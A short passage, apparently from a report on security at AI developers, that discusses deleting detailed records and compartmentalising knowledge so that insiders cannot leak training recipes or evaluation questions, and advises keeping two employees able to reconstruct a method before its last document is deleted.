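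Staff are less likely to remember detailed material. A researcher may remember the idea behind a training recipe but not its hundreds of settings, and few people could recite 500 questions with their grading rules. If the details have been deleted, a thief couldn't easily get them by recruiting a member of staff. Compartments limit what staff can reveal from memory as well as from files, because fewer people ever learn the whole method.

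Some deletions also do less harm to the developer than they seem to, because engineers remember what was deleted. If they remember a method well enough to teach it to a rival, they can probably write it down again when the developer needs it. The developer loses that option when they leave, so before deleting the last document that describes a method, it should check that at least two current employees could reconstruct it.
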